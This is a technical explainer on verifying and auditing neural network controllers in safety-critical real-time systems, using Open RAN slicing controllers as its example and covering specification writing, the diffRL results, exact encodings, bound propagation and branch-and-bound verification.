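# Verifying and auditing neural network controllers in safety-critical real-time systems

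## Neural network controllers in real-time systems and what it means to verify one

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that takes measurements of a technical system and chooses the next action on it. Control engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a power grid or a radio cell. The controller and plant form a closed loop, because each action changes the plant and so affects the measurements the controller uses to choose its next action. These controllers already steer vehicles, move robot arms and regulate parts of power systems, and researchers have built them to divide the capacity of mobile networks among users. Verifying such a controller means establishing, by proof where possible, that it meets a precise requirement in every situation the requirement covers.

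The loop fits on one line. Let x(t) be the state of the plant at step t, π the controller, and f the law by which the plant moves from one state to the next. Then

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, their tutorial on proving properties of learned controllers. They argue that testing alone cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical uses require. Much of the difficulty comes from the nesting of π inside f. Each action affects the state from which the controller must choose its next action, so an error can carry forward in a way that a classifier's mislabeling of a single photograph does not.

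### How a controller learns, and why nobody can read it

Engineers obtain π in two main ways. In reinforcement learning the network starts with arbitrary weights and improves by trial and error. At each step it observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a number r, the reward. The training algorithm then shifts the weights so that actions with good consequences become more likely. What it tries to maximise is the expected sum of all future rewards,

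J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s(t), a(t)) ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Nobody has to say what the right action would have been. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, see in this much of the method's appeal for radio networks, since no one has a complete model of traffic, movement and radio channels from which to work the right action out. The word "deep" refers to the many-layered network that does the learning.

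Trial and error on a live network would break service guarantees, so training mostly takes place in a simulator. The controller may then do worse on the live network than in training because the simulated traffic or delays were inaccurate.

The other way to train the network is by imitation. Engineers record what an expert does, such as a human pilot or an optimisation program too slow to run live, and train the network to give the same action for the same measurements. This needs no reward and no dangerous experiments, but the training data cover only the situations the expert encountered. A small error can therefore take the plant into a situation for which the network has no example to follow.

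Neither route involves writing down what the controller must never do, and an engineer cannot recover those prohibitions from the finished weights. A very small network can still be read as a rule. Li and colleagues give the toy function ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, where ReLU replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers alone. Up to x = 0.5 the answer is 3, and beyond that it is 2x + 2. *Performance Characterization of dApps in Open Radio Access Networks* (Boeira, Baena and colleagues, 2026) includes among its test programs a modest network for sensing which radio frequencies are in use. It has layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons, with 163,840 weights between those layers alone. Each of the 896 neurons has a threshold like the one in the toy function, and whether a neuron is on or off depends on the neurons before it. The network does, in a sense, contain rules, but there are far too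 many to list, and no single weight represents anything an engineer would recognise as a policy.

### Deadlines in Open RAN

A controller in a real-time system must produce a correct output by a deadline. The deadline is hard if a single late output counts as a system failure, and soft if a late output is just less useful.

The Open RAN architecture (O-RAN) for mobile networks sorts control applications by their deadlines, which vary widely in length. A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network made up of antennas and base stations. Base stations traditionally came as closed products from one supplier. O-RAN splits them into components with open interfaces and lets third parties supply the control software. An alliance founded by five operators in 2018 writes the O-RAN specifications, and operators such as Vodafone have begun to install it. The control applications run on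 platforms called RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs). RICs host controllers in the sense used here and need not contain a neural network.

| Control loop | Application | Where it runs | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 s | rApp | Non-real-time RIC, within the network's management system | Policies, model training, long-term planning of slices |
| 10 ms to 1 s | xApp | Near-real-time RIC, at the network edge or in a regional cloud | Handover, load balancing, division of capacity among slices |
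| Below 10 ms | dApp | Inside the base station's own processing units | Scheduling of individual transmissions, steering of radio beams |

The division of tasks follows Lu and colleagues and *dApps* (2025), a proposal for the fastest loop. That loop is the least settled. Lu and colleagues note that current O-RAN specifications do not treat dApps as a standard tier. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the alliance's research group is still studying the interface through which dApps would reach the base station. For now, the base station itself decides what to transmit in each slot, which lasts a millisecond or less.

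The times in the table cover more than the neural network's computation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decision engines in network control, points out that collecting the state, sending messages and carrying out the action all take time from the same interval. In the dApp cycle that Boeira and colleagues describe, the base station encodes the radio samples and passes them to the dApp, which processes them, forms a control action and sends it back. All of this, including the round trip between the two, has to fit within 10 ms, on processor cores that the dApp shares with the base station. Half a millisecond of overhead from the software packaging already uses 5% of that time. Showing that a hard deadline always holds therefore requires an upper bound on the time of every phase (the worst-case execution time) rather than an average for the neural network.

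### A controller that divides a radio cell

Most of the worked examples are in the middle loop. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) describes an xApp, trained by deep reinforcement learning, that sends a base station new settings every 250 ms. The base station's users are divided into three network slices, each a share of the network for users with similar needs. One slice is for ordinary mobile broadband, one for large numbers of simple devices such as meters, and one for traffic that needs very short delays and high reliability. For each slice, the xApp sets how many physical resource blocks to reserve (a block is the small unit of frequency and time in which a base station allocates capacity). It also picks one of three scheduling rules for sharing those blocks among the slice's users. The simplest rule serves the users in turn.

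Its inputs are each user's bitrate, number of packets sent, and number of bytes waiting in the buffer. A second network compresses these before they reach the controller. Soundrarajan and colleagues worked with logs of two versions of the controller, recorded in an emulated city network. One version was rewarded for a high bitrate in the broadband slice, and the other for keeping the low-delay slice's buffer short, as a stand-in for delay.

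A controller can keep the average buffer short and still let it fill for a few seconds in a situation that was rare in training, and this will barely change the reward. A bad division of blocks also has effects beyond its own 250 ms. Packets pile up, the longer queue becomes part of the next input, and the controller may then be in states it has rarely visited. Soundrarajan and colleagues say this feedback is why such controllers are hard to check, since the computation that verification tools need grows exponentially with the number of steps. At four decisions a second, the controller takes 345,600 steps a day.

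A single late answer matters less here than a wrong one because the base station schedules each slot itself and can keep using the last division it received. The 250 ms deadline therefore looks soft, at least until several answers in a row fail to arrive.

### When a telecom controller is safety-critical

Unlike a flight controller, which can kill people by moving the wrong control surface, a network-slicing controller can harm people only indirectly, by disrupting communications for someone who needs them at that moment, such as a person calling an ambulance, a train driver waiting for instructions, or a grid operator sending a switching command by radio.

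The outage at the Australian operator Telstra on 8 July 2026 followed this path. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), which Telstra commissioned, traces it to a time server in Melbourne. Technicians had replaced the server's chassis to fix a power supply. When the server came back at 2:50 a.m., its GPS card had reset, and because the card lacked a firmware update for a known fault in the way GPS counts dates, it started sending out a date in 2006. Engineers had connected the card in October 2025 as a workaround for an unreliable time source, and this had given the Melbourne server the highest rank among the network's clocks. The other time servers could take their time from one another in a circle, and most of them soon adopted the 2006 date. Equipment across the network then accepted it. Telstra's chief executive told a Senate inquiry that authentication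 certificates failed as a result, according to CNA's *Telstra CEO points to undocumented software change for outage in Senate testimony*.

Some users could not make calls, including calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number. Telstra carried out 639 welfare checks after failed emergency calls, and the operator of the interstate rail network, which talks to train drivers over Telstra's 4G, paused passenger services, according to The Straits Times' *Australia rail services resuming after Telstra outage*. The investigators later found eight more failed emergency calls, and Telstra identified no adverse outcomes from them, according to SBS News' *Independent review finds Telstra failed to prioritise systems behind major network outage* (2026). Two people died in connection with a September 2025 emergency-call outage at the rival operator Optus, which followed a botched firewall upgrade, as Manekar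 and Lahiri (2025) reported in *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade*.

No neural network was among the causes of the Telstra incident, but the case is still relevant to learned controllers. Technology Audit Partners found that, behind the technical fault, Telstra had never classed network timing as a function whose failure could bring down the whole network, and so had given it too little staff, review and documentation. How critical a component is depends on what relies on it, which is easy to overlook when the component only distributes the time or allocates radio blocks.

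A workable test of whether a telecom controller is safety-critical is whether a wrong or late action could cut off a service on which someone's safety depends, with nothing else in the network to prevent it. By this test, a slicing controller in a cell that carries only video and web traffic is not safety-critical, but it becomes so, with no change to its weights, once a railway's radio moves into one of the slices. It may stop being safety-critical if the base station reserves a minimum number of blocks for emergency and railway traffic regardless of the controller's output.

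### Three claims, and three activities that people confuse

Someone who deploys such a controller claims that it does no harm, performs well enough to be worth having, and computes its decisions in time. Evidence for one of these claims is not strong evidence for the others. A program that always gave each slice a third of the blocks would compute its decisions at once but perform badly. A learned controller might raise the average bitrate substantially but starve the low-delay slice in one decision out of 100,000, which is three or four times a day in the example above. A proof about the number of blocks that π assigns holds even if the processor takes a full second to compute the assignment.

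Verification, explanation and audit address these claims in different ways. Formal verification proves that a model of the system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. Explanation tells a person why the controller chose an action, for instance which measurement weighed most. It helps engineers find faults, but convincing explanations of a thousand decisions don't prove that the next one will be correct, and Soundrarajan and colleagues state that explainability alone does not guarantee reliable operation. (They use "verification" more loosely, to include quick consistency checks while the controller runs.) In an audit, someone who did not build the system examines the evidence for what others claim about it. The Telstra investigation was an audit in this sense. The investigators read documents and interviewed staff, and found, among other things, that the only record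 of the time servers' configuration was on the devices themselves.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. A counterexample is a specific input or closed-loop run that violates the specification.

The slicing controller is required to reserve at least 10 blocks for the low-delay slice whenever more than a certain number of bytes are waiting there. To check a property like this, many verifiers compute a range that is sure to contain every output the controller can give for such inputs. If the range is 12 to 30 blocks, the property holds for all the inputs. If it is 8 to 30, the result is inconclusive, because the computed range is deliberately too wide and the lowest true output may well be 11. The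 verifier can then split the inputs into smaller sets and compute a tighter range for each, or search for an input for which the controller reserves fewer than 10 blocks. The tool that Li and colleagues describe therefore returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An "unknown" is not evidence for or against the controller.

### Having the weights, or only the answers

Computing such a range requires the weights. An examiner without them can only feed the controller inputs and observe its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With white-box access, the examiner can also inspect the weights and the network's internal activity. Casper and colleagues also describe outside-the-box access, which covers the code, the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. In their view,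 black-box access permits far less scrutiny than the other two.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should accept no less than black-box access, because queries yield concrete evidence about the system itself, work whatever is inside it, and can be repeated at will. For controllers, however, querying is quite limited. A single counterexample found by querying refutes a claim of safety, but queries cannot show that no counterexample exists. With only ten inputs, each at a hundred levels, there are 10^20 combinations, and an examiner making a million queries a second would need about three million years to try them all. A query also returns only the controller's action, not its effect on the radio cell, so an examiner who cares about the closed loop also needs the plant, or a simulator good enough to trust.

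With the weights, the plant model and the records all to hand, the work runs roughly in this order:

1. State what the controller must and must not do, and by when.
2. Prove what one can about the neural network by itself.
3. Prove that controller and plant stay safe together.
4. Bound the time that every decision takes.
5. Check that the deployed program computes the same function as the verified network.
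6. Test, with proper statistics, whatever proof cannot reach.
7. Explain individual decisions to the people who must answer for them.
8. Supervise the controller while it runs, with a fallback controller ready.
9. Keep the records that an outside auditor will need.

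## Stating what the controller must and must not do

A verifier cannot check whether a controller "keeps the railway safe". It can check a statement about numbers, namely that for every input in some region the output meets some constraint. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSpec*, write such a specification as

for all x: φ_X(x) ⟹ φ_Y(N(x)),

where N is the neural network, φ_X(x) is true when x lies in the region, and φ_Y is true of the acceptable outputs. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and the constraint an interval, because verifiers handle these shapes efficiently.

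### From a hazard to a box and an interval

Suppose a railway's messages travel in the low-delay slice. The hazard is a message that arrives too late, and the operator promises that waiting data will leave within 20 ms. *Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization* (Tehrani and Alsoliman, 2025) links such a promise to radio blocks by requiring that the blocks assigned to a packet between its arrival and its deadline carry at least as many bits as it contains. If 5,000 bytes (40,000 bits) are waiting and one reserved block carries 200 bits in each 1 ms slot, that block carries 4,000 bits in 20 ms, so the slice needs ten blocks. One line of the specification therefore requires the controller to reserve at least 10 blocks whenever between 4,500 and 5,000 bytes are waiting and every other input is within its normal range. Larger backlogs need additional lines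 with higher minimums.

A proof takes the numbers in this specification as given. The 200-bit figure holds only in decent radio conditions, and the controller that Soundrarajan and colleagues studied does not receive channel quality as an input. The engineer has to assume the worst channel the guarantee covers or add channel quality to the inputs. That controller also receives its measurements through a compressing network, whose outputs have no physical units. The input box therefore has to bound the raw measurements, and the verifier has to treat the two networks as one.

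### Why there is no answer key

In image recognition, labels supply much of the specification. A photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after someone adds a little noise, so the network should still give the same label. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* that control tasks rarely have an equivalent to these labels. For example, when a video-streaming controller chooses a bitrate based on the state of the connection and a partly filled buffer, it is hard to call any one choice incorrect.

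Reinforcement learning makes this worse. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best action in a given state is unknown before training. After training, the main evidence of the best action is the network being examined. The reward helps little because it scores long runs of decisions, and giving the low-delay slice 12 blocks or 14 may lead to almost the same total. Experts do agree about extreme cases, such as that a slice with a full buffer should get some blocks, and hand-written specifications tend to focus on these cases.

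Earlier work on networked controllers mostly checked point properties, for which the engineer picks one concrete state and the verifier checks how the controller acts in a small neighbourhood around it. *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (2021) reports that establishing a network's resistance to manipulated inputs takes minutes. whiRL, a tool from the same year, can follow a controller over several steps, but it also starts from states that the engineer fixes. Point properties cover very little of the input space. For a slicing controller with 19 inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, a neighbourhood of 0.01 on either side of one state fills about 5 × 10^-33 of that space.

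A symbolic property leaves the state as a variable, so one statement covers a whole operating range. Zangooei and colleagues compare two actions of the same controller. This lets them require that a tiny change in the measurements should not change the number of blocks much, without knowing what the right number is.

### One formula for robustness and monotonicity

Let X be the operating range, π the controller and s a small change to its inputs, with a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i for each input i. The general property is

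for all x in X and all s with l_i ≤ s_i ≤ u_i: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d,

where f measures the difference between the two actions and d is the tolerance.

Robustness follows from letting every input move a little in either direction. Set l_i = −ε and u_i = ε for all i, and take f(y, z) = |y − z|. The property becomes

|π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d,

so noise of up to ε in the measurements may shift the action by at most d.

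For monotonicity, only one input moves, and only one way. If a longer queue should never cost a slice its blocks, let the queue length rise by up to ε_i, hold all other inputs still, and take f(y, z) = y − z. Then

π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ d,

which allows the number of blocks to fall by at most d when it should stay level or rise. For an action that should fall as the input rises, swap y and z. The sign is easy to get wrong. The general definition of an increasing controller in Zangooei and colleagues' paper has z − y, which limits the rise instead of the fall, although their later property for congestion control has the right sign. A verifier given the wrong sign would faithfully prove the wrong thing.

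The same formula can find the states in which a learned controller and a simple baseline disagree most. The formula does not measure how well the controller performs. A network that always gives every slice ten blocks is perfectly robust and monotonic, so these properties are worth checking only on a controller that already performs well.

### Two copies of one network

Most controllers of this kind score each possible action and take the one with the highest score. Existing verifiers work best when the engineer knows in advance which action that will be, but nobody knows this for a whole operating range. Zangooei and colleagues' tool, diffRL, works around this problem in four steps.

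1. It makes two copies of the network with the same weights, and gives x to one copy and x + s to the other.
2. It lists every pair of actions (i, j) that would break the property if the first copy chose i and the second chose j.
3. For each pair, it asks a solver whether any permitted x and s lead to those two choices.
4. If every pair is impossible, the property holds. If one is possible, the solver returns the x and s that produce it as a counterexample.

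Splitting the property like this does not weaken it, and the number of queries stays manageable because these controllers have few actions. A video controller with six bitrates and a tolerance of three levels needs 6 queries for a monotonicity property. A slicing controller with 30 levels and a tolerance of 16 needs 105. A robustness property needs twice as many, since the action can jump in either direction.

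Zangooei and colleagues tried diffRL on three controllers. Pensieve chooses the bitrate for the next few seconds of video, CMARS decides how many radio blocks a network slice gets, and Aurora adjusts how fast a computer sends packets.

| Controller | Inputs | Network | Actions | Solvers | Part of each input's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 25 | Layers of 64 or 128 neurons (27,142 or 103,174 weights) | 6 bitrates | Gurobi, alpha-beta-CROWN | 60% to 100% |
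| CMARS | 19 | Two or three layers of 32 neurons | 15 or 30 levels | Gurobi, alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou | Not varied |
| Aurora | 9 | Layers of 128 neurons | Continuous | Gurobi, alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou | 70% and 100% |

The solvers come from three families of methods, and each had ten minutes per query. The inputs could change by up to 0.01. Each controller had to be robust and satisfy two monotonicity properties. For example, CMARS should not give a slice more blocks because other slices have become busier, or fewer because the slice's own radio channel has got worse. Aurora has no list of actions to pair up, so the solvers looked for a small input change that turned a clear increase in the sending rate into a clear decrease. For robustness, they also looked for the reverse.

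For Pensieve, the solvers settled most queries when each input was restricted to the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but timed out more often as the range widened towards 100%. The larger network sometimes broke the rule that more throughput should not lower the bitrate. It did so most often early in training, but a few violations lasted to the end. Further training also made some queries unsafe after a solver had proved them safe, so a proof holds only for the weights that were checked and does not carry over to the next update.

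The two sizes of Pensieve had nearly identical rewards throughout training, yet the solvers left about 45% fewer queries unresolved for the smaller one. This is only one pair of networks, but it suggests that an engineer who wants a proof should first find out how small the network can be before the reward drops. The solvers also failed on different queries. For the larger network, about 60% of the queries that one solver resolved timed out on the other, compared with 35% for the smaller.

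With Aurora, all three solvers proved all three properties on the middle 70% of each input's range. On the full ranges, Gurobi found a violation of each property and the other two solvers ran out of time. With nine inputs, the middle 70% of each range covers only 0.7^9, or 4%, of the full box. In the other 96%, at least one measurement is unusually high or low, and problems often start in such states.

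For CMARS, Zangooei and colleagues give counts for each solver. With Gurobi, and with all three properties added together, they are:

| CMARS network | Queries | Proved impossible | Violation found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 15 levels | 112 | 84 (75%) | 28 (25%) | 0 |
| Two layers, 30 levels | 420 | 416 (99%) | 4 (1%) | 0 |
| Three layers, 15 levels | 112 | 0 | 50 (45%) | 62 (55%) |
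| Three layers, 30 levels | 420 | 377 (90%) | 6 (1%) | 37 (9%) |

These percentages can mislead, because a single violation refutes a property. Gurobi found at least one violation of each of the three properties on all four networks, so even the two-layer network with 30 levels, which passed 99% of its queries, satisfied none of them. On the three-layer network with 15 levels, Marabou found 80 violations where Gurobi had found 50, so some queries that appear unresolved in the table are unsafe.

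### From 3 blocks to 29

One violation involves the same two-layer network with 30 levels. The cell has little traffic, few active devices and no recent breach of the service agreement, and the controller gives the slice 3 blocks. Changing each input by no more than 0.001 can raise that to 29. If the maximum device count is 1,000, a change of 0.001 in that input is one device.

This can happen because the controller picks the highest of 30 separate scores. Nothing in its structure links 3 blocks more closely to 4 than to 29, so when the scores for 3 and 29 are close, a tiny change can switch the choice from one to the other. Zangooei and colleagues observe that a mathematical limit on how fast the scores can change does not prevent this, because a small change can still alter which score is highest.

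In an idle cell, 26 surplus blocks for one slice do little harm until another slice suddenly needs them. A counterexample from the two-layer network with 15 levels is more worrying. The queues are about half full, many devices are active, and the slice has recently missed its guarantees. The controller gives the slice 9 blocks, but after a small change in the inputs it gives only 1. The score for 9 blocks falls from 0.705 to −0.018, so the switch did not result from a near tie in the scores.

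The solver may combine inputs in ways that never occur in a real cell. A proof still holds, because it covers more states than it needs to, but someone has to judge whether each counterexample is possible and, if it isn't, tighten the input region and run the query again. These two counterexamples are hard to dismiss, because every cell has quiet nights and the controller exists to handle busy slices that have just missed their guarantees.

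### Generating specifications automatically

Writing properties by hand takes expertise and leaves gaps, so several groups have tried to derive them from data. Jin and colleagues train a decision tree on recorded inputs and correct outputs. Each path from the root to a leaf sets limits on the inputs, which together define a box. They derive the permitted outputs for each box from the data in it. For a numerical output, the permitted interval is the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. They discard any interval wider than a fifth of the full output range, because a network can satisfy a very wide interval whatever it outputs.

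One of Jin and colleagues' tests used measurements from an emulated Open RAN network, where the task was to predict a user's next uplink throughput from earlier values. Human experts wrote rules such as "if throughput has risen steadily, it will keep rising". These rules were right 89.62% of the time when they applied, but their recall, the measure of coverage, was only 38.86%. The generated specifications had a recall of 99.97% and were right 71.89% of the time. Dividing the input space into a regular grid did slightly better overall on this task, but that method becomes unworkable with many inputs. Because the data contradict the generated specifications in 28% of the cases they cover, these specifications describe usual behaviour and are not a basis for safety requirements.

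The method also has a statistical guarantee, but it is weaker than it looks. With 50,000 data points, the true accuracy of a specification is at most 0.55 percentage points below the observed accuracy, with 95% confidence. However, Jin and colleagues count an error only when a data point lies inside the box and breaks the constraint, and then divide the number of errors by the total number of data points, including those outside the box. A specification whose box contains 1% of the data therefore has an observed accuracy of 99% even if every point in the box breaks the constraint.

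A throughput predictor can be checked against the next measurement, which arrives soon afterwards. For controllers whose outputs can't be checked this way, Chaudhary and colleagues derive specifications from the older, rule-based algorithms that neural networks are replacing. Their tool, SpecTRA, divides the input space into cells and keeps those with at least one possible action that neither of two trusted algorithms chose. It then merges neighbouring cells into boxes. For Pensieve it produced 30 specifications. One permits only the two lowest bitrates when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video and the last three downloads were slow (up to 6.6, 6.6 and 9.2 seconds).

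For three sizes of Pensieve, alpha-beta-CROWN proved between 1 and 5 of the 30 specifications and refuted between 20 and 28. Not every refutation is a fault, because people train neural networks to beat the old algorithms, which sometimes means disagreeing with them. Chaudhary and colleagues offer the specifications as guidance, but some violations are plainly bad. With one piece of video left in the buffer and a slow last download, one network chose the highest bitrate, where the older algorithm would have chosen the lowest. An operator could likewise use its previous slicing rule as a source of questions about the new controller.

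### How a specification goes wrong

Specifications can cover regions so narrow that a controller satisfies all of them and is still unchecked in nearly every situation it will meet. Chaudhary and colleagues measured how often earlier hand-written specifications applied to states recorded while the older bitrate algorithms were running. The specifications published with whiRL applied to between 1% and 9% of the states, and those from a 2023 verification competition applied to none. On states recorded from Pensieve itself, whiRL's specifications and the generated ones both had low coverage, at about the same level.

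The tolerance can be too loose. In the CMARS tests with 30 levels it was 16, so a jump of 15 blocks counted as acceptable. If the railway needs ten blocks, a controller that drops from 20 to 5 because of 1% noise would have passed. Tolerances also add up, because the property limits only the effect of a single change of up to 0.01, and two such changes in a row could take the allocation from one end of its range to the other. A loose tolerance keeps the number of queries down, but the right value depends on the hazard, here on how many blocks the slice can lose before messages arrive late.

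Sometimes a specification constrains the wrong quantity. Specifications often use a short queue as a proxy for low delay, as in Soundrarajan and colleagues' example, but delay also depends on how fast the queue drains. At a megabyte per second, a thousand bytes drain in a millisecond. A train at the edge of the cell might get only a thousand bytes per second, so the same queue would take a second to drain, fifty times the 20 ms limit. A proof that the queue never exceeds a thousand bytes would be correct in both cases, so it would not show that the delay limit is met.

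A system can meet a limit on an average despite the same kind of failure. In *Flexible RAN Slicing in Open RAN with Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zangooei, Golkarifard and colleagues (2023) introduced CMARS and trained it to keep the expected violations of each service agreement below a threshold. Some of those agreements limit only an average delay or data rate. If 99 packets take 5 ms and one takes a second, the average is about 15 ms, which is within a 20 ms limit.

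Tehrani and Alsoliman instead state the guarantee as a probability,

Pr(delay > D_max) < ε,

and train the controller to meet it with as few blocks as possible. Turning this into a reward took some care. When a slice is so short of blocks that every packet is late, a few more blocks leave the probability unchanged, and the controller then learns only that using fewer blocks pays, until it asks for none. They reshaped the reward to avoid this, and report average delays 38% lower than those of rival methods, which included controllers trained on average delay.

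Even this guarantee does not restrict when the late packets occur. If 1% of packets may be late and traffic is steady, every packet could be late for 14 minutes of each day, which would be an outage for a train driver. A safety requirement therefore also needs a limit that applies to every decision, such as the minimum of ten blocks. *SafeSlice* (2025) enforces such limits by replacing an unsafe division of blocks with the nearest safe one. It uses a second trained model to estimate which divisions are safe, and that model also needs a specification.

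## Proving a property of the network by itself

To prove a property, a verifier searches the input region given in the specification for an input whose output violates the constraint. If none exists, the property holds. For a slicing controller with 30 levels, checking the requirement of at least 10 blocks takes nine searches, one for each allocation from 1 to 9 blocks. Each search looks for a state in which that allocation gets the highest score.

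Weighted sums cause little trouble in such a search, because solvers handle linear equations and inequalities well. The difficulty lies in the ReLU neurons. Each is either active, passing on its input z, or inactive, with an output of 0. A network with two such neurons is enough to show how the main methods differ:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1.

The largest possible y is 2, for example at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

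### Exact encodings

An exact encoding describes each neuron as a choice between two linear cases. If a is the neuron's output, then

(z ≥ 0 and a = z) or (z ≤ 0 and a = 0).

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) accepts this form directly. One part of the solver chooses cases, and another checks whether the resulting linear constraints can all hold at once. A solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) has no "or", so engineers add a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1. With l and u as lower and upper limits on z (l below 0, u above it), the neuron becomes

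a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·δ, a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces a = z, and δ = 0 forces a = 0. The example has four cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2·x1 | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

Both encodings therefore give the exact maximum. With n neurons, however, there can be 2^n cases, and general-purpose solvers used to be too slow to work through them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple queries about networks of 300 neurons, with a limit of four hours. The SMT solvers each solved at most two, and Gurobi solved three. Their own solver, Reluplex, solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

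Reluplex delays the choice between cases by temporarily allowing a neuron's output not to match its input, then repairing these mismatches one at a time. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and we want to know whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. The solver starts with every value at 0, raises the output to 0.5, and balances the sum by raising the first neuron's output to 0.5. That neuron's input is still 0, so the solver raises it to 0.5 too, which makes x = 0.5 and the second neuron's input −0.5. All the constraints now hold, and the solver has not had to choose between cases. Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons was enough to settle the rest.

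### Intervals and linear relaxation

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, passes ranges forward through the network. In the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 2, and y ≤ 4. This bound is correct but loose. The first neuron reaches 2 only if x2 = 1 and the second only if x2 = −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. Interval arithmetic misses this because it tracks each neuron's range separately.

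Linear relaxation keeps the connection by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers. For l < 0 < u,

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This time x2 cancels out. (A MILP solver that temporarily lets δ take fractional values gets the same upper line, so it starts from the same bound of 3.) In a deeper network, the CROWN algorithm does this substitution backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Where a weight is negative, the upper bound uses the neuron's lower line. The algorithm also needs l and u for every neuron, which it can get by running the same procedure on the earlier layers. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient in training.

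The slope α affects only the lower bound here. Setting α = 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2·x1 ≥ −2, while setting α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. The "alpha" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to adjusting these slopes to tighten the bounds.

### Branch and bound

If the bound is too loose to settle the property, a verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. To prove y ≤ 2, split on the first neuron:

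1. If it is inactive, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, and this branch is finished.
2. If it is active, y ≤ x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which can still reach 3. Split this branch on the second neuron.
3. With both active, y = 2·x1 ≤ 2. With only the first active, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

Three branches were enough because the first one needed no further split. Avoiding splits saves more work in larger networks, where a good early bound removes a whole subtree of cases. The "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to weights that add each branch's conditions, such as "this neuron is inactive", to the bound.

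A verifier can also split the input box into smaller ones. More neurons stay in one state throughout a smaller box, and the two lines fit the remaining neurons more closely. In the example, a square of side d in the corner at x1 = x2 = 1 has the bound 2 + d/2. With d = 1/8 the bound is 2.0625, so input splitting can prove y ≤ 2.1. It would never finish proving y ≤ 2, because the second neuron changes state exactly at that corner and the bound stays above 2 however small the square is. A requirement with a little slack is easier to prove than one that the network only just meets.

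| Property | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Splitting on both neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 4 | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| y ≤ 3 | Unknown | Proved | Proved |
| y ≤ 2 | Unknown | Unknown | Proved |
| y ≤ 1.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Refuted, for example by x1 = 1, x2 = 0 |

In practice, a verifier usually searches for a counterexample before it attempts a proof. Alpha-beta-CROWN takes a large batch of inputs and moves each one step by step towards a violation, without leaving the input region. If it finds no violation, it tries a single pass of bound propagation. If that doesn't prove the property, it splits the problem into pieces, and it can bound tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. Li and colleagues give this as the main reason it scales better than SMT and MILP solvers, which make little use of such hardware.

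### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed input quickly by running the network. It is as hard as any problem in NP because a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause of three terms contains at least one true term. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a clause with terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

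1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The formula has a solution exactly when these outputs can add up to the number of clauses.

The encoding must also restrict the inputs to 0 or 1. The construction printed in the paper fails because it allows x = 0.5. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 instead allows only 0 and 1, so the theorem still holds.

A complete verifier whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the network therefore exists if and only if P = NP, which is an open question. Even if P and NP differ, the theorem does not show that verification must take exponential time. The figure of 2^n is the number of cases in a naive search and does not set a lower limit on the running time of other methods.

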